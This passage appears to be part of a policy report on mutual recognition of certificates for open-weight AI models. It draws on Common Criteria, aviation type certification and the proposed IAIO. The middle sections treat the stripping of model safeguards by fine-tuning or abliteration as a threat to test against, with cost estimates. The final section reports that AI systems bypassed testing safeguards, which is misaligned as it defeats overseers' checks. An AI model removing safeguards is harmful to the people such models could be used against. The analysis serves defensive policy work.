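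How much of the MindSpore certificate other countries recognise depends on its evaluation assurance level (EAL). The level, from 1 to 7, describes how thoroughly evaluators examine a product, not how many security features it has. Evaluators work mainly from design documents and tests at EAL2, and also study source code at EAL4, the level at which MindSpore 1.9 passed. Germany and the other countries in SOG-IS, an older European agreement, recognise the full evaluation. Japan, which belongs only to the wider arrangement, has to recognise only what an EAL2 evaluation would have covered.

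### Why members narrowed recognition in 2014

Under the old arrangement, NIAP, the American scheme, accepted foreign certificates up to EAL4. On 8 September 2014, 26 governments ratified a revision that came fully into effect three years later. Members now have to recognise a certificate only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a shared profile exactly, in which case recognition can extend to EAL4. A profile sets out the security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and comes with instructions for testing them.

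The members said they wanted to make ordinary products more secure without making certification slower or more expensive. They also wanted comparable and reproducible results, and to spare companies from certifying one product against several similar sets of national requirements, according to the Common Criteria Portal.

*Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), by the testing company atsec, gave a harsher explanation. It said that the management committee had "utterly failed to establish a common and sufficiently high standard" and that some countries no longer trusted others' higher-level certificates. Laboratories like atsec earn money from detailed evaluations, so they had a reason to dislike the reform. But the members' emphasis on comparable results suggests that they shared atsec's concern. When the committee agreed on the plan in 2012, everyone supported shared profiles, but two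 countries objected to the EAL2 limit (CCRA, 2012).

Higher levels leave more to an evaluator's judgement, such as which parts of the source code to study closely and which attacks to try. A shared profile replaces some of that judgement with instructions. ND iTC, the international group that writes the profile for network devices, has a mandatory test document that sets what evaluators test and in how much depth. The Network's first joint exercise had no such document for its reading test, and three competent teams each got a different score.

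The members stopped fully accepting EAL4 certificates issued without a protection profile. A laboratory's assurance that it attacked Model H thoroughly would be much like one of those certificates, so members might not fully accept it either.

Profiles take a long time to write. The group for dedicated security components, such as chips that store keys, began recruiting in April 2016 and published its first profile in September 2020. At that pace, a profile for fine-tuning resistance would be out of date before anyone used it. The biometrics group has partly solved this problem by keeping its lists of attacks on fingerprint, face, eye and vein recognition in separate "toolboxes", which it can revise without rewriting the profile. A group writing a fine-tuning profile could do the same and update its toolbox every few months.

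### The exception for national security

The arrangement lets a member refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the member's laws, particularly if the product is meant to protect classified information. In practice, a government can add conditions to its own purchases without declaring a foreign certificate invalid.

The United States does this openly. Its scheme enforces a federal purchasing policy for national security systems, according to Rolf's *US NIAP Overview* (2025). atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* explains that the scheme also requires exact conformance with its own profiles. A foreign evaluation can still satisfy these conditions. For example, atsec's *Common Criteria Certificates* lists a version of BIG-IP, a network product from the American company F5, under both the Swedish and American schemes. MindSpore would have more trouble meeting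 them, because the American scheme does not appear to have a profile for AI frameworks.

The National Security Agency (NSA) conducts an additional review of products for classified systems. The 2020 version of NSA's *Components List* includes the vendor's supply chain, foreign ownership and record of fixing flaws among the factors the agency considers. A Huawei product could therefore pass every test and still be rejected because of who owns the company. Germany also requires separate government approval for products that protect classified information.

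A similar exception for open weights would let the Pentagon refuse Model H while a hotel chain relied on the model's certificate. The exception would have to stay about that narrow, because recognition would cover very little if governments could invoke national security as broadly as the United States did in its June order against Anthropic.

### China's separate scheme and the EU's single one

China belongs to neither the issuing nor the accepting group. It evaluates products under its own standard, GB/T 18336, which Huawei says has the same requirements as Common Criteria, but CCRA members have no duty to accept Chinese certificates. China's Cybersecurity Law requires certain network and security products to pass certification or testing by an approved Chinese body before sale. To issue certificates under the arrangement, China would have to let foreign experts inspect its certifier.

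Chinese companies get around this by applying abroad. TrustCB lists Huawei and ZTE products among those it has handled. Moonshot could do the same before publishing a model, because a commercial laboratory in Delft would work under contract and keep the details confidential, as SGS Brightsight did with its full technical report on MindSpore.

Beijing could still have a say, because China's draft catalogue requires an export licence for private installations abroad, and that requirement might also cover a laboratory's servers.

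The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC, which the European Commission built on the older European agreement. National schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, so a new version of MindSpore could be certified in the EU only under the EUCC. The scheme is voluntary for companies. Approved certifiers, including private ones such as atsec, can issue certificates that are valid throughout the EU.

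Recognition under the EUCC goes further than under the CCRA, because EU countries accept the certificate under a shared law. A European certificate of fine-tuning resistance would fit naturally within the EUCC, but the scheme covers hardware and software security in general and has no profile for AI models that resist modification.

### When the owner is the attacker

Common Criteria mostly assumes that a product's owner will help keep it secure. The buyer of a firewall wants it to work, reads the manual and installs updates. Brown reminds MindSpore's customers that their own systems have to meet the assumptions in the security target. Someone who removes Model H's safeguards also has a lawful copy, but will ignore any assumption that hinders them. A certificate of fine-tuning resistance therefore cannot depend on how the holder behaves.

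Smart cards are a closer comparison, since a bank card has to protect its secrets from a thief who is holding it. Common Criteria evaluators can handle such cases because they grade attacks by difficulty. The manual used for MindSpore has a points scale for this, on which an attack that fine-tunes away Model H's refusals scores roughly as follows.

| Factor | The attack on Model H | Points |
|---|---|---|
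| Time | Less than a day | 0 |
| Skill | Competent, but not expert | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 |
| Access | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Rented AI servers | 0 to 4 |

The total is 3 to 7 points. Even the lowest level requires a product to withstand every attack that scores below 10. Even if the servers added the full 4 points, Model H's safeguards would have to withstand a competent attacker for more than two weeks. Judging by the evidence from Hossain and colleagues, current models fall far short of this. A smart card can reach the higher levels because its chip hides the keys, whereas anyone who downloads a published weight file can read all of it.

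Updates also help less with open-weight models. Under the EUCC, a certificate holder has to provide security updates and monitor publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, according to atsec. If Z.ai published a more resistant version of GLM-5.3, honest users might switch to it, but attackers would keep the old one. It would make more sense to require the developer to repeat the test as new attacks appear and to fix any weakness in its next model. Members normally list a certificate for five years, which would be far too long for open-weight models.

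The defined configuration causes fewer problems at first, because Brown identifies MindSpore by the version numbers of three components, and file hashes would identify a model even more precisely. But while a MindSpore customer who changes the configuration loses the benefit of the certificate, an attacker changes Model H's configuration on purpose, so the laboratory has to test many altered versions of the certified file.

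Vendors apply for Common Criteria certificates because some customers demand them. The American scheme, which is supported by a federal purchasing policy, completed 81 evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, partly because few British buyers or developers wanted them. Moonshot already has millions of users without a certificate of fine-tuning resistance, so it would probably apply for one only if large customers or governments insisted.

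### What a shared profile would specify

A profile for fine-tuning resistance would name the attacks that every laboratory has to try, supply the code and set how much effort to spend. France and Germany already limit effort in some security evaluations, and they recognise each other's fixed-time certificates under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Evaluators work for a set period, and a product passes if it withstands their testing for that long.

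Suppose a profile gives the attacker 5,000 harmful training examples, 10^20 operations of computing and 80 hours of working time, and that an attack has to stay within all three limits. Each example is 1,000 tokens long, and the attacker trains on the whole set three times, which makes 15 million tokens per run. For Model H, which uses 60 billion parameters per token, one run takes

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^6) ≈ 5.4 × 10^18 operations.

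The computing limit allows 18 runs, each with different settings. A model with 8 billion parameters needs only 7.2 × 10^17 operations per run, so the same limit would allow 138 runs. But if a tester needs two hours to set up and check each run, the 80 hours allow only 40.

The larger model, Model H, is therefore tested less thoroughly. If each run has an independent 5% chance of breaking the safeguards, the laboratory has an 87% chance of breaking the small model's safeguards but only a 60% chance of breaking Model H's, even though Model H is probably more dangerous. Raising the computing limit to 3 × 10^20 operations would solve this, since working time would then limit both models to 40 runs.

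Forty runs on Model H would take about 150 hours on one AI chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, though in practice the laboratory would spread the work over many chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the runs would cost $450. Very large models use chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the cost would be $4,500, in line with the House committees' estimate for Z.ai's model.

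The working-time limit matters most for attacks that involve little or no training. Abliteration needs only a few hundred prompts and little computing power, so only the tester's time restricts how many variations the laboratory can try. The limit on examples mainly excludes well-resourced attackers. The certificate would give no assurance against a rival company that retrained Model H on two million examples of hacking.

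The profile would also need a pass mark, which the Network has left to individual governments. Common Criteria lets governments take different positions on a shared profile. In 2014 Australia, Britain, Germany and Sweden each published a statement on the proposed requirements for USB storage devices. Governments could likewise share a star-rated fine-tuning test but each require a different number of stars.

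### Extending accreditation to AI

Some researchers want to use certification to connect national AI rules more generally. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, describes companies that do not know which standards to follow or which firms to hire to check their compliance. Its plan for standards bodies and international organisations would make certification and assurance a "unifying layer". Its plan for governments schedules verification systems for two to four years after the start and cross-border integration for three to five.

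Accreditation could help with choosing a certifier, because accreditation bodies in different countries assess one another, much as CCRA members do. A buyer in Lagos could then trust an accredited certifier in Toronto without knowing anything else about it.

Accredited certifiers already audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but those certificates cover an organisation's procedures, not the models it publishes. To accredit laboratories to test models for fine-tuning resistance, accreditation bodies would need an agreed test for judging the laboratories' competence, and none exists.

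A harder problem arises when a developer never applies for certification. Common Criteria partly addresses this by allowing someone other than the developer to sponsor an evaluation. Amazon could pay for an evaluation of Model H before offering it to customers, or Siemens could do so before building it into a product. The lowest level, EAL1, is designed so that evaluators can work without the developer's help, and a fine-tuning test needs little more than the published weights.

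But an outside sponsor cannot repair the model if it fails, and has little reason to pay for testing if it expects a failure. Common Criteria certifiers publish lists of products that passed, so a model missing from the list may have failed or gone untested. A government could fund tests of the most widely used models and publish the failures too. It would then need an appeals process for developers, such as DeepSeek, that had never agreed to the test, and other governments would have to decide whether to recognise a failure as readily as a pass.

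## Mutual recognition of aircraft type certificates

Aviation authorities depend on each other for as long as an aircraft type stays in service, because some defects appear only after years of flying. A type certificate is a government's approval of an aircraft design, such as the Boeing 737 MAX. The first certificate comes from the state of design, the country with authority over the company responsible for the design. The state of design must also resolve safety problems that appear later, under Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Other countries decide whether to recognise the certificate, and each makes the final decision about aircraft in its own register.

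Under the same division of work, China would be the lead certifier for Model H, and Germany, Nigeria and the United States would be importing authorities.

### Acceptance and validation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognise each other's approvals under a 2011 agreement. EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out three procedures for doing this. Its current revision took effect in November 2023, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

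| Procedure | What the importing authority does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Relies on the foreign approval and issues nothing itself | Minor design changes, repairs, many parts |
| Streamlined validation | Issues its own certificate within 15 or 20 working days, without a technical review | Simpler changes that need a new certificate, most new propellers and piston engines |
| Technical validation | Reviews selected parts of the design, then issues its own certificate | New airliners |

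Although the FAA and EASA are close partners, each still reviews the other's certificates for new airliners. But they keep the review narrow. The importing authority writes a work plan that names what it will examine, such as new technology, exemptions from the rules, and subjects on a list it has published in advance. EASA's list for large American aeroplanes, for example, includes multicore processors. EASA staff need a justification and a manager's approval to review a test report, and the FAA can challenge any item that falls outside the agreed criteria.

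For everything else, the FAA checks the aircraft against the European rules and certifies to EASA that it complies. If the two agencies disagree about what a rule means, the one that wrote the rule decides.

In the earlier example of two countries with different limits on harmfulness, a Chinese certifier would check Model H against both limits, certify it for China and refuse to certify it for Germany. Germany would keep its own limit and repeat only the tests in its work plan.

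### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading led a software function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA had validated it the same year.

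Other authorities would normally have followed the FAA on the Boeing 737 MAX, since the FAA acts for the state of design. On 11 March 2019 the FAA affirmed that the aircraft was airworthy, but China ordered its airlines to stop flying it the same day. Indonesia followed nine hours later. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU acted on 12 March, and EASA's order also barred foreign airlines from flying the MAX into the EU. EASA's reasons included similarities between the crashes and its lack of direct access to the investigation. Canada and then the United States grounded the aircraft on 13 March. By 18 March all 387 MAX aircraft in airline service were grounded.

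The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including those of China and the EU, to help examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff. Delegation is common in aviation, but the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge Boeing's work on it. Boeing had made MCAS much more aggressive during development without consistently updating the safety documents. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of the function.

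The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, its lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the regulators on the panel had already described similar oversight failures.

The panel found that the FAA had followed its rules for modified aircraft, which let it concentrate on the changed parts of a design first certified in 1967. Those rules did not require a full analysis of how the changes interacted with the rest of the aircraft. AI developers also build new models on old ones, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and a certifier that checked only the changes a developer declared might miss new abilities.

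### Three separate returns to service

The authorities cleared the aircraft in the reverse of the order in which they had grounded it.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and reviewed much more of the flight controls than just MCAS. Its conditions differed slightly from the FAA's; for example, it temporarily banned autopilot use for some high-precision landings. China took a year longer than the United States to approve the changes, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The pandemic and poor relations with Washington may have contributed to the delay, so its length is not a reliable measure of China's technical doubts.

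AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading regulator. Foreign authorities stopped relying on the FAA's judgement of the MAX, but they did not reject American certificates in general, and older Boeing models kept flying.

Recognition survived partly because the importing authorities did not depend on it completely. They had the legal power to ground an aircraft and, in the larger countries, engineers who could judge the repair. Smaller authorities could follow whichever large one they found most convincing. The FAA also helped by letting foreign regulators, including Chinese ones, examine its work. Governments setting up a system for open-weight models would need similar powers and skills before they relied on each other, because they could not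 build them during a crisis.

The US–EU procedures still rest on "mutual confidence", but their wording has changed. EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2019), the previous revision, gave a finding by one authority the same validity as if the other had made it. The current revision gives that validity to a "recommendation for a finding". Neither revision's statement of principles explains the wording, but the newer one seems to leave the finding itself to the importing authority.

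### China's C919

China's aviation regulator certified the C919, a competitor to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, in September 2022. Its state-owned maker, COMAC, has more than 300 firm orders from China's three largest state-owned airlines, according to Air Data News.

The C919 is a direct precedent because its Chinese certificate is technically detailed, yet Western authorities do not accept it automatically. China has aviation safety agreements with both the EU and the United States, but these only provide a route to validation. Fortune (2024) reported that COMAC's smaller ARJ21 had been in commercial use since 2016 and still had no FAA certificate. COMAC has largely avoided seeking FAA validation for the C919 and has concentrated on its application to EASA.

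In April 2025 EASA's executive director, Florian Guillermet, said validating the C919 would take three to six years. That made approval unlikely before 2028, according to Australian Aviation's *China's C919 narrow-body jet undergoes European flight tests*. European pilots have since flown the aircraft in Shanghai. In July 2026 they were finishing these test flights and had found no major hardware risks, according to unnamed sources cited in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). On 20 November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described Western validation as a multi-year process. EASA is not known to have approved the aircraft by early December.

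A Chinese certificate has some value abroad even without EASA's approval. Wu reports that airlines in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam fly nine of COMAC's C909s (formerly called ARJ21s). Air China flies the C919 to Mongolia every day. Many other buyers are waiting for Western certification. In *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*, Chen (2026) reports that an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said European or American certification would increase the C919's opportunities.

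COMAC therefore has a commercial reason to let European pilots and engineers examine its aircraft. Moonshot and Alibaba have much less reason to let Europeans examine their models, which already have foreign users without being certified.

The case also shows that a safety review can become part of a trade dispute. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported claims that Airbus deliveries in China were late because Europe had been slow to approve the C919. If that is true, China was using commercial pressure to influence a technical decision. A European body that refused to certify Qwen or DeepSeek could expect similar pressure from Beijing, and a Chinese body that refused to certify American models might face it from Washington.

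A three-year validation would be too slow to be useful for AI models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2. At that pace, it would launch 18 more models while one was being validated.

### Copies cannot be grounded

An authority that refuses to recognise an aircraft can enforce its decision. In June 2019 the airline Norwegian tried to fly an empty 737 MAX from Málaga to Stockholm. Germany refused it entry to its airspace, and it diverted to France. Model H's weights can cross the same border without anyone's permission. Aircraft also have registration numbers and need runways, maintenance and insurance, whereas nobody knows how many copies of a published model exist or who holds them.

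Grounding the MAX prevented further crashes while Boeing repaired it, and airlines had to make the required changes before carrying passengers again. Withdrawing Model H's certificate would leave every downloaded copy working, and nobody could make an attacker install a repaired version.

Defects are also easier to trace in aircraft than in open-weight models. Investigators know which type of aircraft crashed, and they usually have its flight recorders. Someone who attacks a hospital with a modified copy of Model H may leave no sign of which model they used, so the certifier might never learn that the safeguards had failed.

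The analogy fits hosted models better, because a government can order Amazon to stop offering Model H much as it can ground an airline's fleet.

### Arrangements that could transfer

Having the country of origin lead certification makes sense for open weights because only China can readily require the Hangzhou company to delay the upload. China would need to add a real test of safeguards, which its export registration does not appear to include, and keep the certifier independent of the developers. Even the FAA, with its long experience and large technical staff, relied too heavily on Boeing's account of MCAS.

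Timing would matter more for open-weight models than it does for aircraft. The US–EU procedures allow concurrent validation, in which a manufacturer applies to both authorities during development so that the importing authority's requirements can influence the design. In sequential validation, the foreign authority starts after the home authority has finished or nearly finished its work. A sequential review of open weights would often begin after publication, too late to prevent the release. Under a concurrent review, Germany could send its requirements to the Chinese certifier before the upload and receive a statement of compliance. The company would not have to send its unpublished weights to Europe, but Germany would have to trust the Chinese certifier's statement.

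Importing authorities could also limit their own tests to a published list of differences. In a test like the one by Hossain and colleagues, Germany could accept the Chinese results for eight of the nine attacks and repeat only the ninth, which would take 40 runs instead of 360. Its list might also include requests in German or an unfamiliar model design. MCAS is a reason to check a few items outside the list too, because an authority cannot list a danger it hasn't been told about. The FAA and EASA already audit samples of each other's routine approvals.

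The duty to share information about defects may transfer best to open-weight models, because it is useful even when nobody can recall the product. Under the US–EU procedures, the authority of the state of design must tell its partner about known unsafe conditions and how to correct them. In emergencies, it does so before publication. The importing side must also report dangerous failures to the authority of the state of design. If the two authorities disagree, the importing authority can issue its own safety order after consulting its partner.

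The procedures also cover recognition of failures, which Common Criteria's lists of certified products leave out. If the FAA revokes the type certificate of an American aircraft, EASA revokes its own certificate for that aircraft. If EASA revokes the type certificate of a European aircraft, the FAA investigates and makes its own decision.

For Model H, investigators in Manila could report the hospital attack to the Chinese certifier, which would warn the other authorities. Hosting companies could then remove the model, hospitals could strengthen their defences, and certifiers could add the attack to their next test.

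But these warnings could be dangerous in a way that most aircraft defect reports are not. An account of how someone removed Model H's safeguards would help anyone with a copy do the same, and a rival government might keep a useful technique for its own hackers. A narrower duty could require authorities to share the file's hash, the safeguard that failed and the attacker's budget, but not the method. That would be enough for a host to stop offering the model, but another certifier would need the method to confirm the failure.

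## Proposals to certify countries or create an international body

Aviation authorities approve each other's aircraft and also assess each other as regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, not companies or models, and certified states would restrict trade with uncertified ones.

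Under this plan, Germany would check whether China had a certificate, not whether Model H did. If China had one, Germany would trust Chinese regulators to have dealt properly with the Hangzhou company. This is close to equivalence, except that an international body would decide whether China's rules were good enough. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would save money if every country had similar rules.

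### What a certified country would have to do

States could choose their own legal methods of meeting the IAIO's minimum standards. Trager and colleagues sketch one method, based on three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence before training a large model, for example one that takes more than 10^24 operations. It would describe the training, data and hardware, and the developer or an outside body would assess the risks.
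- **Companies.** A company that trains such models would need a licence that depended on its security, its record and how it shares its models.
- **Data centres.** A centre with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips would need a licence, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the suggested threshold and Model H about 14 times, so both would need licences.

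Regulators would also control access to the finished model. The paper's measures include preventing "impermissible forms of fine tuning" and unauthorised copying of weights. A developer can prevent these only while the weights stay on its own servers, so a regulator would have to decide before publication whether the safeguards were strong enough.

The IAIO would audit whether a state had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. A country without enough experts, such as Nigeria, could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

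### How trade would enforce the rules

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. It would rely on its members' trade laws, which would put pressure on other states in four steps:

1. Certified states refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them.
2. They also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries, and may stop exporting models and AI products.
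3. An uncertified country that wants those customers or chips then has a reason to adopt the standards.
4. Each country that joins enlarges the closed market, which gives the next one a stronger reason.

Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports made with AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $3 billion a year. If certified states buy a share *s* of those exports, staying out costs the country $10 billion × *s* a year. Based on these costs alone, the country is better off joining once *s* exceeds 30%.

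Agreements like this often fail because each member would rather leave the burden of punishing a violator to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest a stronger version, in which the IAIO certifies a state only if the state has written the trade restrictions into its own law. Members would then enforce the rules by default, and a state that wanted to spare a violator would have to get the rules changed.

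The stronger version depends more on large members staying. If certified states bought 45% of the country's exports and a member that bought 20% left, their share would fall to 25% and the country would do better outside. Its departure would then weaken the next country's reason to stay. Trager and colleagues warn that a few important departures could set off such a cascade.

### The precedents

The paper draws on examples from aviation, shipping and finance. The FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and the EU and China have related policies. The International Maritime Organization audits states' control of shipping, and ships from states that fail can be detained or barred from foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls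 on a grey or black list.

Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This suggests that outside pressure can change laws. It is less clear that such pressure reduces crime, because money laundering is hard to measure, as they acknowledge. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a huge increase in passengers, but better aircraft and navigation must explain much of the decline.

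In all three industries, a government can enforce the rules at a runway, a port or a bank. Finance is the closest comparison because money also crosses borders as data, but each transfer needs a bank at both ends. Someone who has downloaded Model H can run and copy it without an intermediary.

### Applying the plan to a free download

A free download has no seller, price or customs form, so an import ban would not stop it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods. They expect export controls to adapt, but do not explain how.

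The import ban would be easier to apply to products made with the model. If China were uncertified and a factory in Vietnam used Model H to design a washing machine, Germany would have to refuse the machine. To enforce this, customs officers would need a record of every model used in the design. The paper describes a comparable system for timber, in which the Forest Stewardship Council's auditors follow certified wood through each company that handles it. Models would be harder to trace than wood because a factory may not know which model its design software contains. Cursor's customers, for example, did not know that Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model.

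The optional limit on exporting models would cause a bigger problem. Publishing weights makes them available in every country at once, so a certified state that applied the limit strictly could not let its developers publish frontier models while any country remained uncertified. That would stop Meta's open releases as well as Moonshot's. The paper does not resolve this conflict. It treats open-source models mainly as a danger, for instance because they could let smaller actors threaten the great powers.

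The licences would be more useful for open weights than the trade rules because they would apply before training, when the weights do not yet exist and the developer needs a lot of computing power. Few countries have companies that can train a frontier model, so the system could work without most governments if it covered nearly all of those countries. Distillation and further training of published models would weaken this advantage, because they need much less computing power.

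### If China stayed outside

If the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan were certified and China was not, the threat to withhold chips would put little extra pressure on China, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips there. An offer to resume sales might be more persuasive. However, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, so China could meet every standard and still not get the chips.

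The data-centre licences could have more effect. The White House alleged that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. If Thailand were certified, it would have to stop its data centres from serving unlicensed Chinese developers.

In theory, the ban on goods would put the most pressure on China, because its factories sell to all these markets and can use Chinese AI in almost anything they make. For the same reason, governments would hesitate to impose it. A ban on everything designed with Qwen would raise prices and invite retaliation, and Siemens would have to remove Qwen from its software. Moonshot gives its weights away, so it would lose mainly its paying customers abroad. It could still publish its next model, which attackers could then download.

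Trager and colleagues think such restrictions could comply with world trade law, which allows measures to protect safety and security if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. They are less certain about restrictions based on how a product was made. A ban on washing machines designed with Model H would be one example, since the machines themselves might be safe.

### If China joined

If China were certified, its regulator would have to examine Model H before release. The regulator could delay the upload and inspect the weights without sending them abroad. Trager and colleagues consider this an advantage because national regulators would act as a "firewall" between companies' secrets and the international body.

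Other governments would have to rely on occasional audits of the regulator. A regulator that caught 95% of unsafe models would probably pass such an audit. But if developers submitted 20 unsafe models and the regulator's errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that it approved at least one.

The penalty is also too large for a single mistake. If Model H's safeguards proved easy to remove, the IAIO could withdraw China's certificate, but its members would then have to restrict trade with one of the world's largest exporters over one model. China would know they were unlikely to do so. A graded penalty like the FATF's grey list would be more credible. The IAIO might, for example, require foreign testers to examine the country's next few releases.

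China would also have to resolve the conflict over exports, since its draft catalogue automatically licenses open releases. Members could agree that a developer may publish any model that passes a common test of tamper resistance, even if some countries remain uncertified, which would give the test a clear legal purpose. But perhaps no current open-weight model could pass a strict test, in which case China would in effect be agreeing to stop publishing its strongest models for now.

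### Alternatives and criticism

Trager and colleagues expect disagreement among the great powers and suggest a club of aligned countries could start first. It could act faster and share sensitive information more freely, but other states would have less reason to respect its standards.

A tougher system would inspect companies' facilities directly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023), whose lead author also worked on the IAIO proposal, describes options ranging from self-reporting to audits of countries to inspections of large data centres. Inspectors might find a training run that a national regulator had missed or hidden. But governments would be more reluctant to let them in, especially if they suspected a rival of seeking commercial or military secrets.

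Other researchers doubt that a powerful new body is realistic. In *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), Roberts, Hine and colleagues argue that competition between states and weaknesses in existing international institutions would make one hard to establish. They would rather strengthen those institutions and coordinate them better. Their criticism of new central bodies applies less to a small IAIO that only audits regulators, but members would still have to agree on standards and penalties.

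The proposal also assumed that leading AI states would soon adopt liability rules and licensing, or something close to it. This has mostly not happened. The American review is voluntary, EU developers do not need approval before a release, and China's registration does not appear to require information about safeguards. If governments set up an IAIO now, it would have few national licensing systems to certify.

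### Which countries could recognise foreign certificates

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is the closest thing to an international comparison. It uses public information up to 31 August to examine how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Its lead researchers were Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the IAIO proposal. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI.

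The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier for each one: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. One indicator covers recognition of certificates, cross-border disputes and enforcement. The answers to its six questions affect the tier as follows.

| What the country has | Effect on its tier |
|---|---|
| An accreditation body that has signed an international recognition arrangement | Counts only towards S |
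| An agreement or joint statement with another country on regulating AI | Counts only towards S |
| A way to handle cross-border AI disputes or complaints | Enough for C |
| Joint investigations or similar cooperation on AI since 2024 | Enough for B |
| Rulings or decisions on foreign AI providers since 2024 | Enough for B |
| Compliance reviews or market-access rules for cross-border AI services | Enough for C |

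Tier A requires both items that are enough for Tier B and at least one of the items that are enough for Tier C. Tier S requires all six items.

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, or at most seven, reached S or A. Even this figure overstates their readiness to recognise certificates, because a country can reach A without signing any recognition arrangement. Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek would be enough for a B, although it restricted a foreign service instead of recognising one. A country that had signed both an accreditation arrangement and a regulatory agreement, but had none of the other four items, would get a D.

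The accreditation arrangements also cover laboratories and certifiers in many industries, so a country can sign one without having a laboratory whose staff know how to attack an AI model.

The World Internet Conference charts its results by country but does not combine them into overall scores or a ranking. The sample leaves out many countries that might rely on foreign certificates, including Nigeria and the Philippines. The researchers answered "no" when they found no public evidence, which may count against countries that publish little.

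Results for related indicators suggest that many countries lack the groundwork for a shared system. More than 40% of the countries scored S or A for independent verification, but only about a fifth did for controls on deploying AI. Fewer than 30% did on an indicator that combines data, supply chains and open-source models, and a country can get an A on that indicator without having any rule on open models.

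The report recommends starting with joint evaluations and later exploring mutual recognition of their results. It also suggests releasing open models in phases, depending on their capabilities and how people could misuse them. Support from a group that includes Chinese companies and institutes is encouraging, although the report does not represent any government's position.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

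On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. The appeal, published by Stubb's office as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), warns that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch.

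*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories of the call want mandatory testing of frontier AI and raise the possibility of an international oversight body. The European Commission has backed the call. *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026) reports that about 30 countries, including Canada and South Africa, had signed by early November, and that Norway was urging the EU to focus on concrete results.

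The call is a political statement, not a treaty, and is not known to address open weights or recognition of foreign tests. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 signatories on 25 September. The United States and China were not among them, and neither is known to have joined since. Without China, the signatories could require tests before a Chinese company offered a model in their markets, but they could not stop the company from publishing the weights in China.

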